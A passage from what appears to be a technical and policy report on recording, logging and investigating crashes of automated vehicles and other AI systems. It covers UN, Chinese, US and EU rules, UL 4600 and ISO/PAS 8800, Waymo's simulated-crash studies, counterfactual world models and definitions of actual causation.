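The rules allow data to be stored outside the car, which leaves a weakness that the same case exposed. If a car uploads its recording and deletes the local copy, the manufacturer may again hold the only one. According to Chen and Hynd, regulators also expect DSSADs to prevent tampering and keep data for a defined period. These safeguards would be stronger if a crashed car had to keep its own copy until an investigator released it.

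### China and the United States

China's mandatory standard for recorders in automated vehicles, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the UN rules, it combines time-stamped events with more detailed data around a collision. Because it predates the final GTR, a manufacturer cannot assume that a recorder built for one will satisfy the other. China is also preparing a broader national regulation on automated driving. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that this regulation would build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

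The United States has no equivalent requirement. Its EDR rule specifies what a recorder must store if a manufacturer fits one, as nearly all do. In December 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten. The 20 seconds is longer than the UN's 7 seconds of images, but an EDR stores neither images nor a list of detected objects.

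The NTSB asked for more in 2017, after investigating the death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Williston, Florida. It recommended that the US Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand automated control systems involved in crashes. It also asked NHTSA to set a standard format for the data and require manufacturers to report crashes and distance driven with such systems engaged.

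NHTSA has gone furthest in requiring companies to report crashes. Its standing order, in force since 2021, covers certain crashes involving an ADS or driver assistance that steers and controls speed under human supervision. In 2026 the agency sought to renew the reporting requirement for three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. Companies write these reports themselves, and Cruise's first reports left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

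Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, wants each report to include more context, such as whether the ADS had left its operational design domain, whether a relevant system had failed, and whether anyone had been assisting the car remotely. If every car had a DSSAD, companies could answer these questions more easily and regulators could check the answers more easily.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the US, wanted the Forum to adopt the GTR. But it warned that DSSAD data, together with safety documents and crash reports, would create a large body of evidence that US courts can order companies to hand over. It asked for rules to prevent litigants from using a company's internal safety analyses as admissions.

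The request resembles Annex 13's protection for cockpit recordings. It has some merit for analyses, because engineers who fear a lawsuit may avoid writing down what they think went wrong. It would be much harder to justify for the crash data themselves, because the Florida plaintiffs built their case on such data, which no official investigation had obtained first.

### Bystanders, journeys and police requests

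A car with eight cameras records everyone near it on a city street, including people who did not choose to ride in it. A DSSAD that overwrites its images unless a trigger occurs is much less intrusive than one that keeps them all. This is another argument against oversensitive triggers, since each false trigger would store the faces of people not involved in an accident.

The UN's EDR rule avoids most privacy problems by leaving out the vehicle's identification number and location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event (EUR-Lex). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), a 2026 proposal extends the exclusion of driver information to any user of a vehicle that either a person or an ADS can drive. EU law also limits national authorities' use of EDR data to accident research and analysis.

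A DSSAD cannot leave out as much and still be useful to investigators. They need times to establish whether the ADS was driving at the moment of a collision, and to match the recording with traffic cameras and phone records. Locations would help them compare the car's map with the real road, which mattered in the Cruise case. But a few months of times and places would also reveal where someone lives, works and sees a doctor. Recording a driver's attention is also a problem because, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes, several American states restrict the collection of biometric data, which could include eye tracking.

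In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need for a specified purpose, and to delete or anonymize the data when they no longer need it for that purpose. A manufacturer could justify keeping images of a collision while investigators work on the case. It would have more difficulty justifying keeping recordings from every false trigger indefinitely, or using images collected for accident investigation to train its next model without a separate legal basis.

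Germany's Road Traffic Act requires cars with highly or fully automated functions to store the position and time whenever control passes between the driver and the system. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Authorities that prosecute traffic offences can request the data, as can people who need it to pursue a claim after an accident. Six months is enough for most disputes about who was driving, but a regulator looking for a pattern across many cars might need the data for longer. The regulator could often use data from which the manufacturer had removed names and exact locations.

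Police may want the recordings to investigate crimes that did not involve the cars. In the United States, they have used warrants to obtain robotaxi footage for this purpose. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee and limits who else may retrieve them, but Congress wrote it for recorders that store speed and braking. It offers little protection to pedestrians filmed by a passing robotaxi.

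## Field data under UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act

The 2026 UN rules govern what a single vehicle saves around a triggering event. Three other documents call for developers to collect field data, which is evidence from systems in everyday use. UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for AI in road vehicles. Both are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes them binding. The EU's AI Act is law, but its duties to keep logs and report incidents have not yet taken effect, and they will not apply directly to cars when they do.

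A hypothetical near miss shows how the documents differ. A robotaxi turning right at 6 metres per second does not yield to a woman stepping onto the crosswalk ahead, although she has the right of way. She jumps back, and the car passes a metre in front of her. Because there is no collision, the car's mandatory recorder will probably overwrite the data.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. For example, the main claim might be that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in one city. That claim would depend on narrower claims, such as that the car yields to pedestrians at crosswalks, and each narrower claim would need evidence from tests, simulations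 or driving.

The current edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is written for driving without human supervision, so it would have been a poor fit for Uber's test car in Tempe, which had a safety driver. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already contained long lists of prompts, which are topics for developers to address. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a limit on how often a car may fail to yield.

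Developers set such limits themselves through safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Under UL 4600, developers are expected to monitor their indicators in the field, investigate incidents, and revise the safety case when the findings contradict it.

Suppose the robotaxi's developer claims that its cars fail to yield to pedestrians at crosswalks in at most one of every 100,000 encounters. The fleet has 2 million encounters a month, so the limit is 20 failures a month. One month the developer counts 31, including the woman who jumped back. If the true rate were exactly at the limit and the failures were independent, 31 or more would occur in only about 1.3 per cent of months. The claim is therefore probably false, and the developer has to change the software, restrict where the cars drive, or withdraw the claim.

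The count does not show why the cars failed to yield. The perception system may have missed the pedestrians, or the prediction stage may have expected them to wait. To find out, engineers need to replay recordings of individual encounters. The previous section estimated roughly 10 gigabytes of uncompressed images per event, so camera data for all 31 would take up about 310 gigabytes. Storage costs are therefore a poor reason to keep only the count.

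The count may also be too low, because a car that never detected the woman would not record a failure. Random checks by people would hardly help. Reviewers who watched 1 per cent of the encounters, or 20,000 a month, could expect to see only 0.2 failures a month at the limit rate. Complaints from pedestrians would reveal some of the missed cases, but not consistently enough to measure a rate.

### Data sets in ISO/PAS 8800

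ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related AI systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can issue faster than a full standard. One of the risks it addresses is "output insufficiencies", which include wrong outputs from a component that is working as its developers built it. For example, a classifier can mislabel a pedestrian without having a broken part or a programming error.

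In the specification's safety life cycle, the developer first derives requirements for the AI component from what the whole vehicle needs to be safe. The developer then designs the component and its data sets, trains and tests it, analyses how it could fail, and assembles the evidence into an assurance argument, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. ISO lists the quality and completeness of data among the matters to consider. UL Solutions, which sells training in the specification, also lists measures after deployment. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, works through the life cycle for a learned object detector.

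For the robotaxi, engineers following this life cycle would check whether the data sets contained enough examples of people who step onto a crosswalk and hesitate. If not, they would add examples, retrain the component, repeat the tests and update the safety argument. This makes ISO/PAS 8800 the most useful of the three documents for tracing a fault to training.

A lower failure rate after retraining does not prove that the missing examples caused the failures if other features also changed, as they did in Uber's post-crash software. An engineer who wants to explain the failures as well as fix them should change only the training data and compare the old and new models on the same recordings.

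### When the AI Act applies, and to what

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products listed in Annex I. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the burden on companies partly to the late preparation of technical standards.

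artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives the old date of 2 August 2026 for incident reporting. But the duty concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice it should begin when the rules for those systems do.

Robotaxis are largely exempt from the EU AI Act. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts products in Section B of Annex I, which includes motor vehicles, from the articles on logging, log retention and incident reporting. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements include the ability to record logs, but not the duties to keep them or to report incidents.

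The waterworks pump is more likely to fall under the Act, because Annex III covers safety components in the water supply. The Act now defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Under the amending law's preamble, a system intended solely for automation or efficiency has no safety function. The waterworks could argue that its controller only automates a valve, and the town could reply that the controller's failure cut off the water.

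### Logs and incident reports

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product after sale, or monitoring its operation by the organization that uses it. The article lists specific data only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Logs for these systems must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

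The pump's command log, with its entry "02:00, open valve B", might therefore satisfy Article 12. A regulator could object that the log does little to identify risks without the three sensor readings. That is the better argument, but Article 12 does not settle the question.

Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, a system's provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An organization using the system has the same duty under Article 26 for the logs it controls. Authorities can obtain a provider's logs on a reasoned request. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years, but the required documents do not include a working copy of the model. An investigator who arrived eight months after an accident might find a description of a pump controller but neither the readings nor the software to replay them.

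The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report to the authorities once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider, or in some cases the user organization, learns of the incident:

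- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days after a death
- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement

The NTSB needed twenty months to determine the cause of the Tempe crash, so a report due within days can't be expected to contain a full explanation. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sensibly allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has criticized terms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident as undefined or vague. If the town's taps run dry at 05:40 and the tank is full again by evening, the disruption may be serious but is hardly irreversible. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for consultation. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft counts misclassifications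 among possible incidents or malfunctions, but a misclassification qualifies as serious only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

The Act also protects evidence after a serious incident. A provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. The rule covers only investigations, so a company might claim that a routine update was not one, even though changing the pump controller's 10 to 2 in an update would destroy the same evidence.

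Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires providers to correct nonconforming systems immediately, so a provider cannot leave a dangerous model running. Saving a copy of the old model and its settings before any change would let the provider make the correction and still preserve the original for investigators.

The table applies the three documents to the robotaxi that failed to yield. The last column shows how the AI Act would apply if its duties covered cars, which they don't under the present rules.

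| | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI Act, if it covered cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Record | What the developer's indicators and incident analysis need | Evidence of how the AI component performs in use | Events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| Keep | Evidence that supports the safety case | Evidence that supports the assurance argument | Logs for at least six months |
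| Analyse | Whether the failure contradicts a claim | Whether the component or its data sets fall short | Causes, immediately, if the system presents a risk |
| Report to an authority | No | No | Not as a serious incident, but yes if the system presents a risk |

The last two entries in the AI Act column come from Article 20. One missed pedestrian might not establish that a system presents a risk, but 31 failures in a month very well might. An indicator that a company adopted voluntarily could therefore trigger a legal duty to investigate and report.

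### The draft standard on AI logging

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, may fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. It had reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The project page for *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, already labels ISO/IEC 24970 a 2026 standard, while the European standards bodies list June 2027 as the publication date for their version.

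A companion European standard, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was also still a draft. Smith explains that such European standards build on the international work and create a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that a company following them meets the corresponding legal requirements. Companies can still comply in other ways.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went out for a vote in November 2025, says that logs "can include" sensor data, outputs, decisions and snapshots of the model's state. An investigator would want all of these for a replay, but that wording does not require developers to record them. The developer chooses which events to log according to risk. Possible triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, and model drift, a gradual decline in how well a model fits the conditions it works in.

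Whether a trigger saves the pump's data depends on how the developer defines an unusual input. In the debris case, a pressure of 3.6 bar and a level of 40 per cent are each ordinary but unusual together, so a trigger that checked each reading separately would save nothing. A trigger that compared pressure with level would respond to both faults, since a level reading of 95 per cent is also unusual at only 3.1 bar. But to build that trigger, the developer would have to suspect in advance that the two readings might disagree.

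### Goals or data fields

A fair criticism of such requirements is that they set goals but let the developer choose which data fields to record. Two companies could meet the same goal with logs too different for an investigator to compare their incidents or explanations. A developer that expects trouble could also choose to log data that supports its statistics but can't be used to replay an incident. Flight recorders avoid these problems by recording a fixed list of parameters.

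The counterargument is that a fixed list of fields would become outdated. A list based on Uber's 2018 software would have required labels and predicted paths, but some end-to-end networks produce neither. CEN-CENELEC's draft similarly warns that "real-world needs often emerge only after deployment". It would at least require developers to justify which events they log and to document the log's structure, so an outsider could challenge a poor choice before an accident. It also cautions that logging adds cost and can slow a system.

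This is a good reason not to prescribe every internal value to be logged, but regulators could still reasonably require the exact inputs, model version and outputs, which any learned component has. To keep the requirement independent of the design, they could test the log by picking a moment from it, having the developer rerun the preserved software on the recorded inputs and internal state, and checking that the result matches the original within a stated tolerance.

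The test should compare scores as well as commands. On an ordinary night with the tank at 95 per cent, the pressure at 3.6 bar and the flow at 12 litres a second, the pump controller's score is 2.4. If the log rounded the pressure to 3.5 bar, the replayed score would be 1.4. Both scores open valve B, so only comparing the scores would show, before any accident, that the log is too coarse to explain the controller's decisions in one.

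## Waymo's simulated crashes: replaying a log and changing it

Once preserved software reproduces the log of an accident, an investigator can change something and simulate the accident again. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published several studies of simulated crashes, and in January 2026 it cited a simulated human driver in defence of a car that had hit a child in Santa Monica, California. The studies explain most of the assumptions behind that defence.

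### Fatal crashes in Chandler, 2008–2017

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, asked how the company's ADS would have handled fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, where it ran a driverless taxi service. They tested the February 2021 software, so the results are dated, but the method is still useful.

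Arizona's records listed 107 fatal collisions in Chandler over the ten years. The researchers obtained documents for 92 of them and dropped one because the road had changed too much. They looked only at the first two parties to collide. The initiator was the party whose unexpected move led to the crash, and the other was the responder. The ADS could replace a car or other light vehicle without a trailer, on Waymo-mapped roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. This left 72 crashes with 91 roles to simulate.

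An outside engineering firm reconstructed each vehicle's movements from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, EDR data. The firm did not know that Waymo would use the results, or for what purpose. This was a sensible precaution because estimating speed from skid marks and witness statements requires judgement. Waymo then loaded the movements into its simulator, which imitated the range, field of view and delays of the car's sensors and included the trees and buildings at each site.

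The researchers shifted the Waymo car's starting point from where the human driver had been, so that it would still meet the other vehicle if neither reacted. Without this shift, the Waymo car could avoid a crash through timing alone. Suppose a driver doing 60 mph in a 40 mph zone hit a car turning left across the road. A Waymo car keeping to 40 mph from the same starting point would arrive after the other car had gone. The researchers also started the Waymo car far enough back that the other vehicle was outside its sensor range.

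This adjustment makes the test harder for the ADS, but the simulation then shows how the ADS would handle a similar conflict, not whether the original crash would have happened at a lower speed. To test whether speeding was a but-for cause, an investigator would have to keep the original timing.

| Role given to the ADS | Simulated | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
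| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The drivers who initiated the crashes had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a safe gap. In their place, the ADS avoided every crash, but its perfect score is less impressive than it looks because it did so mostly by obeying the rules of the road.

The responder results are a better test. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four less severe ones, a vehicle turned left across its path at the last moment, and the ADS reduced the impact speed by 19 to 66 per cent. In one of these cases, the speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11 to 0.7 per cent. The ADS also avoided all ten pedestrians who crossed or walked in its path. Of the 32 crashes it avoided as responder, 20 required no hard braking or sharp steering.

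### A model of an attentive driver

Drivers who had fatal crashes are a low standard for comparison, especially since police reported that many of those in Chandler were impaired. Waymo (2022) released two papers comparing its cars with better drivers. One of them, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, introduced a simulated driver that is always sober and always looking at the hazard. This driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and the researchers acknowledge that no real person drives so consistently.

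The hard part of such a model is deciding when the driver reacts. Older models use a fixed reaction time or draw one from a range. But people respond faster to some events than to others, and real traffic often has no obvious moment from which to measure a reaction time. Waymo's alternative, described in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), measures it from the moment another road user first departs from what the driver expected. The driver responds after enough surprising evidence has accumulated.

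Suppose a driver brakes when accumulated surprise reaches 10 units. A child running into the road might add 20 units a second, and a car creeping out of a side street only 5. The driver would brake after half a second for the child and after two seconds for the car. These numbers are invented, but researchers can set the real ones by fitting the model to recordings of crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road.

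Waymo simulated NIEON in the 16 Chandler conflicts in which the ADS had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The ADS prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84 per cent. Most of the ADS's improvement over the original drivers came from paying attention, which a sober human can also do.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) republished the comparison in April through the engineering society SAE. It is the latest counterpart to the 2021 study, but it has the same crashes and headline figures as in 2022, so it provides no evidence about Waymo's current software.

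NIEON starts from the Waymo car's speed and position at the beginning of the conflict, which is an important limitation in the Santa Monica case. The model can show whether an attentive human would have braked sooner or harder from that point, but not whether a careful one would already have been driving more slowly.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. ReD also simulates how a driver updates beliefs about other road users and chooses between braking and swerving. According to Waymo, ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether.

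ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep events close to what they expect. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a model of this type that also includes looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. Its developers tested it in three very different scenarios, which is a reasonable start but a small sample of the situations in which accidents happen.

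### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, turned left and drove north with nobody aboard. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

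Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, but it doesn't name the model or show the calculation. A news report, *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), attributes the figure to the model Waymo used before ReD, which was very probably NIEON.

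Outsiders can check only part of this. The NTSB's preliminary account, published on 3 March, confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed and no comparison with a human. To check the 14 mph, outsiders would need the car's speed and position over time, when the girl became visible, and the model's settings. Waymo has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, but it is of little help without the crash data. Waymo is a party to the NTSB's investigation, as Uber was after the Tempe crash.

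If the car and a human driver would both brake at a constant 7 m/s², Waymo's claim implies that its car began braking about 0.3 seconds before an attentive human would have. At that rate, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds.

That is entirely plausible for a computer with a clear view. But small errors in the model could noticeably change the 14 mph figure. If the human had braked a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph, and if they had braked a tenth of a second later, it would have been about 16 mph.

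### Would a careful driver have been slower?

The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to 6, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is 225, so if the car had been going 15 mph, the same braking from the same place would have stopped it before it reached her.

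A slower approach would have helped a human driver too. The attentive driver who hit the girl at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph would have hit her at about 8 mph after approaching at 15 mph, and an approach at 12 mph would have let the driver stop in time. These figures assume a reaction time of one second and a car in the same place when the girl appeared. She was crossing from the car's left and had almost reached its right-hand side, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

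This shows that approach speed mattered at least as much as reaction time, though it doesn't prove that a careful driver would have slowed to 15 or 12 mph. Because NIEON takes its approach speed from the Waymo car, a comparison with it is fair evidence that the ADS braked well but can't show whether the car was going at a suitable speed.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution as it approached, given that it was near a school at drop-off time. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the inquiry, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency also intends to examine whether Waymo's cars keep to posted speed limits around schools.

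NHTSA's notice describes the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference affects any model based on surprise, because a driver passing stationary cars outside a school may expect a child to step out. ReD could in principle represent that expectation, but Waymo did not apply it to the Santa Monica crash when it announced ReD. Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026.

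### Rerunning the crash from its log

An investigator with the car's full log could test the approach speed directly. They would first restore the software with its trained parameters, the map, and the calibration that the car was using that morning. The calibration records the exact position and angle of each sensor. If a lidar's recorded angle is wrong by half a degree, an object 50 metres away appears more than 40 centimetres to the side of its true position. The map must be restored with its errors, because a corrected map would have hidden one of the causes of the Cruise car's second movement.

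The second step is open-loop replay, which checks whether the restored software's detections, predictions and commands match the logged ones. If the software detects the girl 0.2 seconds earlier than the log shows, the investigator has to find out why before going further. The Chandler study could not include this check because human drivers leave no log of what they perceived.

After the outputs match, the investigator changes one thing and runs the crash in closed loop. There are three places to make the change.

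| Change | Example for Santa Monica | What the rerun tests |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Limit the speed near schools to 12 mph | Whether a slower approach would have prevented the collision |
| Scene | Remove the Suburban | Whether the blocked view mattered |
| Network's input | Insert a detection of the girl half a second earlier | Whether earlier detection would have been enough |

Changing the network's input directly is the easiest of these to interpret, because it bypasses the sensors. Changing the scene is more demanding, since the simulator has to invent what the cameras and lidar would have measured without the Suburban. (The next section covers formal methods for choosing such changes and deciding which one identifies a cause.)

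### Road users who do not react

In the simplest closed-loop rerun, everyone except the car under test repeats their recorded movements. The Chandler study was similar in that the other simulated driver never tried to avoid the collision, even if the real one had. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because drivers often brake or swerve before a crash, and a simulated driver who does neither makes the collision harder to avoid.

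Replaying other road users' recorded movements isn't always conservative. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down may step out in front of it, and a driver who is following closely may fail to stop. The recording cannot include either reaction, because the car did not slow down in the original drive.

The problem is smaller over very short periods. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that drivers take about a second to perceive and react, so others have little time to respond in the first second or so after the car changes its behaviour. At 7 m/s², the Waymo car's braking in Santa Monica lasted about 0.7 seconds. Recorded movements should therefore be adequate to test earlier or harder braking. They are less suitable for testing a slower approach, which would have begun several seconds earlier and might have changed when the girl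 decided to cross.

### Images that no camera took

As soon as the simulated car leaves its recorded path, the simulation needs camera images from places where no camera was. A driving world model, a neural network that generates video of what a car's cameras would record along a given path, can produce them. Developers often describe these videos as counterfactuals, and in August 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested whether that description is accurate.

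Their objection concerns what the model receives. Let H be the video up to the moment of the change, a′ the new action, and F⁺ the video that the real camera recorded afterwards. A world model normally predicts a future Y from

p(Y | H, a′),

while an investigator wants

p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺),

the future under the new action in the world where F⁺ also happened. In Santa Monica, F⁺ shows the girl running out. A world model that received only the earlier frames, together with an instruction to drive more slowly, might generate an empty street. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that slowing down had prevented the collision.

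Real roads can't show what would have happened if the car had driven differently, so the researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator in which they could run the same event repeatedly. Each of their 186 cases had three versions. In the first, the car followed its original path and an event occurred, such as another car emerging from a side street. In the second, the event occurred but the car accelerated, braked or stopped. The third had the same change of speed without the event. The world model received the first 1.5 seconds and had to generate the next second.

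The researchers scored each generated video V by its resemblance to the second version, P, and the third, U. If Δ(V) is V's similarity to P minus its similarity to U, the score is

R = (Δ(V) − Δ(U)) ÷ (Δ(P) − Δ(U)).

A score of 0 means the event is missing from the video, 1 means the video reproduces it, and 0.5 means the video resembles both versions equally. The table gives the scores for two published models, Vista and DrivingWorld, using one of the study's two measures of similarity.

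| Event | Vista, usual method | Vista with recorded evidence | DrivingWorld, usual method | DrivingWorld with recorded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

With the usual method, most of the videos were closer to the version without the event. This error is dangerous in an investigation because the videos still looked smooth, so a viewer couldn't tell that a car was missing.

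The researchers got the higher scores by estimating how far away each recorded pixel was, redrawing the pixels from the car's new position, and having the world model fill in only what the camera had not seen. The frames had to come from the right moment, since using frames from half a second earlier reduced the score to about 0.4 in a test with a simplified version.

These results are good evidence that a world model's video should not count as a counterfactual unless the model also used the recording of what happened next. They are weaker evidence about the size of the error on real roads, because both world models were given simulator images unlike their training images, which may have lowered their scores. The study collected only ten cases with pedestrians, too few to report separately. It also measured how the videos looked, not whether driving software would have reacted to them differently.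 Zhang and colleagues mention that Waymo has demonstrated its own world model by changing the route of a recorded drive, but they did not test that model.

The redrawn pedestrians still move as they did in the recording, so the remedy does not let them react. The researchers accept that deciding liability would require simulations in which other road users can respond.

An investigator can measure part of the sensor problem in each case by running the preserved software on synthetic images of the unaltered accident, the same check as for compressed images. If the software detects the girl in the real images but not in the synthetic ones, reruns with synthetic images are useless for that crash.

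### Runs that differ

The same software can also behave differently on the same data. One reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that kept four digits would still have 1,000 after adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8 and then 1,001. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two labels with almost equal scores the software chooses.

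Timing also matters, because the parts of a driving system run in parallel and send each other messages. If the planner starts its calculation just before a new detection arrives, it uses the previous one. With ten updates a second, that delays the response by a tenth of a second, which in Santa Monica could have changed the impact speed by a few miles per hour.

Scanlon and colleagues found such variation in Waymo's simulator and attributed it partly to some of the algorithms and partly to message timing. They ran each Chandler case five times and reported the run with the highest injury risk. The outcomes varied only slightly, and they saw no sign that the ADS had made different decisions between runs, such as braking in one and steering in another. Reporting the worst run was appropriately cautious, and the consistency between runs is reassuring for those cases.

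Five runs are too few to rule out a rare failure, though. If the ADS misjudges a situation in one run out of ten, five runs will miss the failure 59 per cent of the time, and thirty runs will miss it about 4 per cent of the time. An investigator who cannot reproduce a logged error should repeat the replay many times before suspecting the log. If the car recorded when each message arrived, the investigator can remove one source of variation by delivering the messages in their original order.

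## Testing which event caused a crash: ACAV, ROCAS and soid

Before rerunning a crash with something changed, an investigator has to decide what to change and what a different outcome would prove. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the problem of actual causation, which means finding what caused one particular event rather than what generally causes events of that kind. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an event counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

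The but-for test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the crash. Suppose a car hits a wall after its braking software has frozen and its brake fluid has leaked away. Fixing only one of these faults would not have stopped the car, so by the but-for test neither caused the crash. If different companies had made the software and the brakes, each could cite the other's fault in its own defence.

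The test also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome if the actual cause had been absent. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, yet most people would call Suzy's throw the cause and not Billy's.

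### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. It describes a situation with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. In the bottle example, Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's rock hits if he throws it and hers has not hit, and the bottle breaks if either rock hits. An investigator can override an equation by setting its variable to a chosen value, then use the remaining equations to work out what follows.

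An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. Both X = x and φ really happened.
2. There is a set W of variables, possibly empty, such that φ does not happen if X takes some other value x′ while the variables in W keep the values w they really had. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X may combine several events, each of which is "part of a cause". If X is a single event and W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

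Holding variables at their real values solves the bottle problem. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the investigator may keep it from hitting while removing Suzy's throw. The bottle then doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never prevents the bottle from breaking, whatever else stays fixed. The third condition keeps irrelevant events from being included in a cause. Without it, as Halpern points out, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

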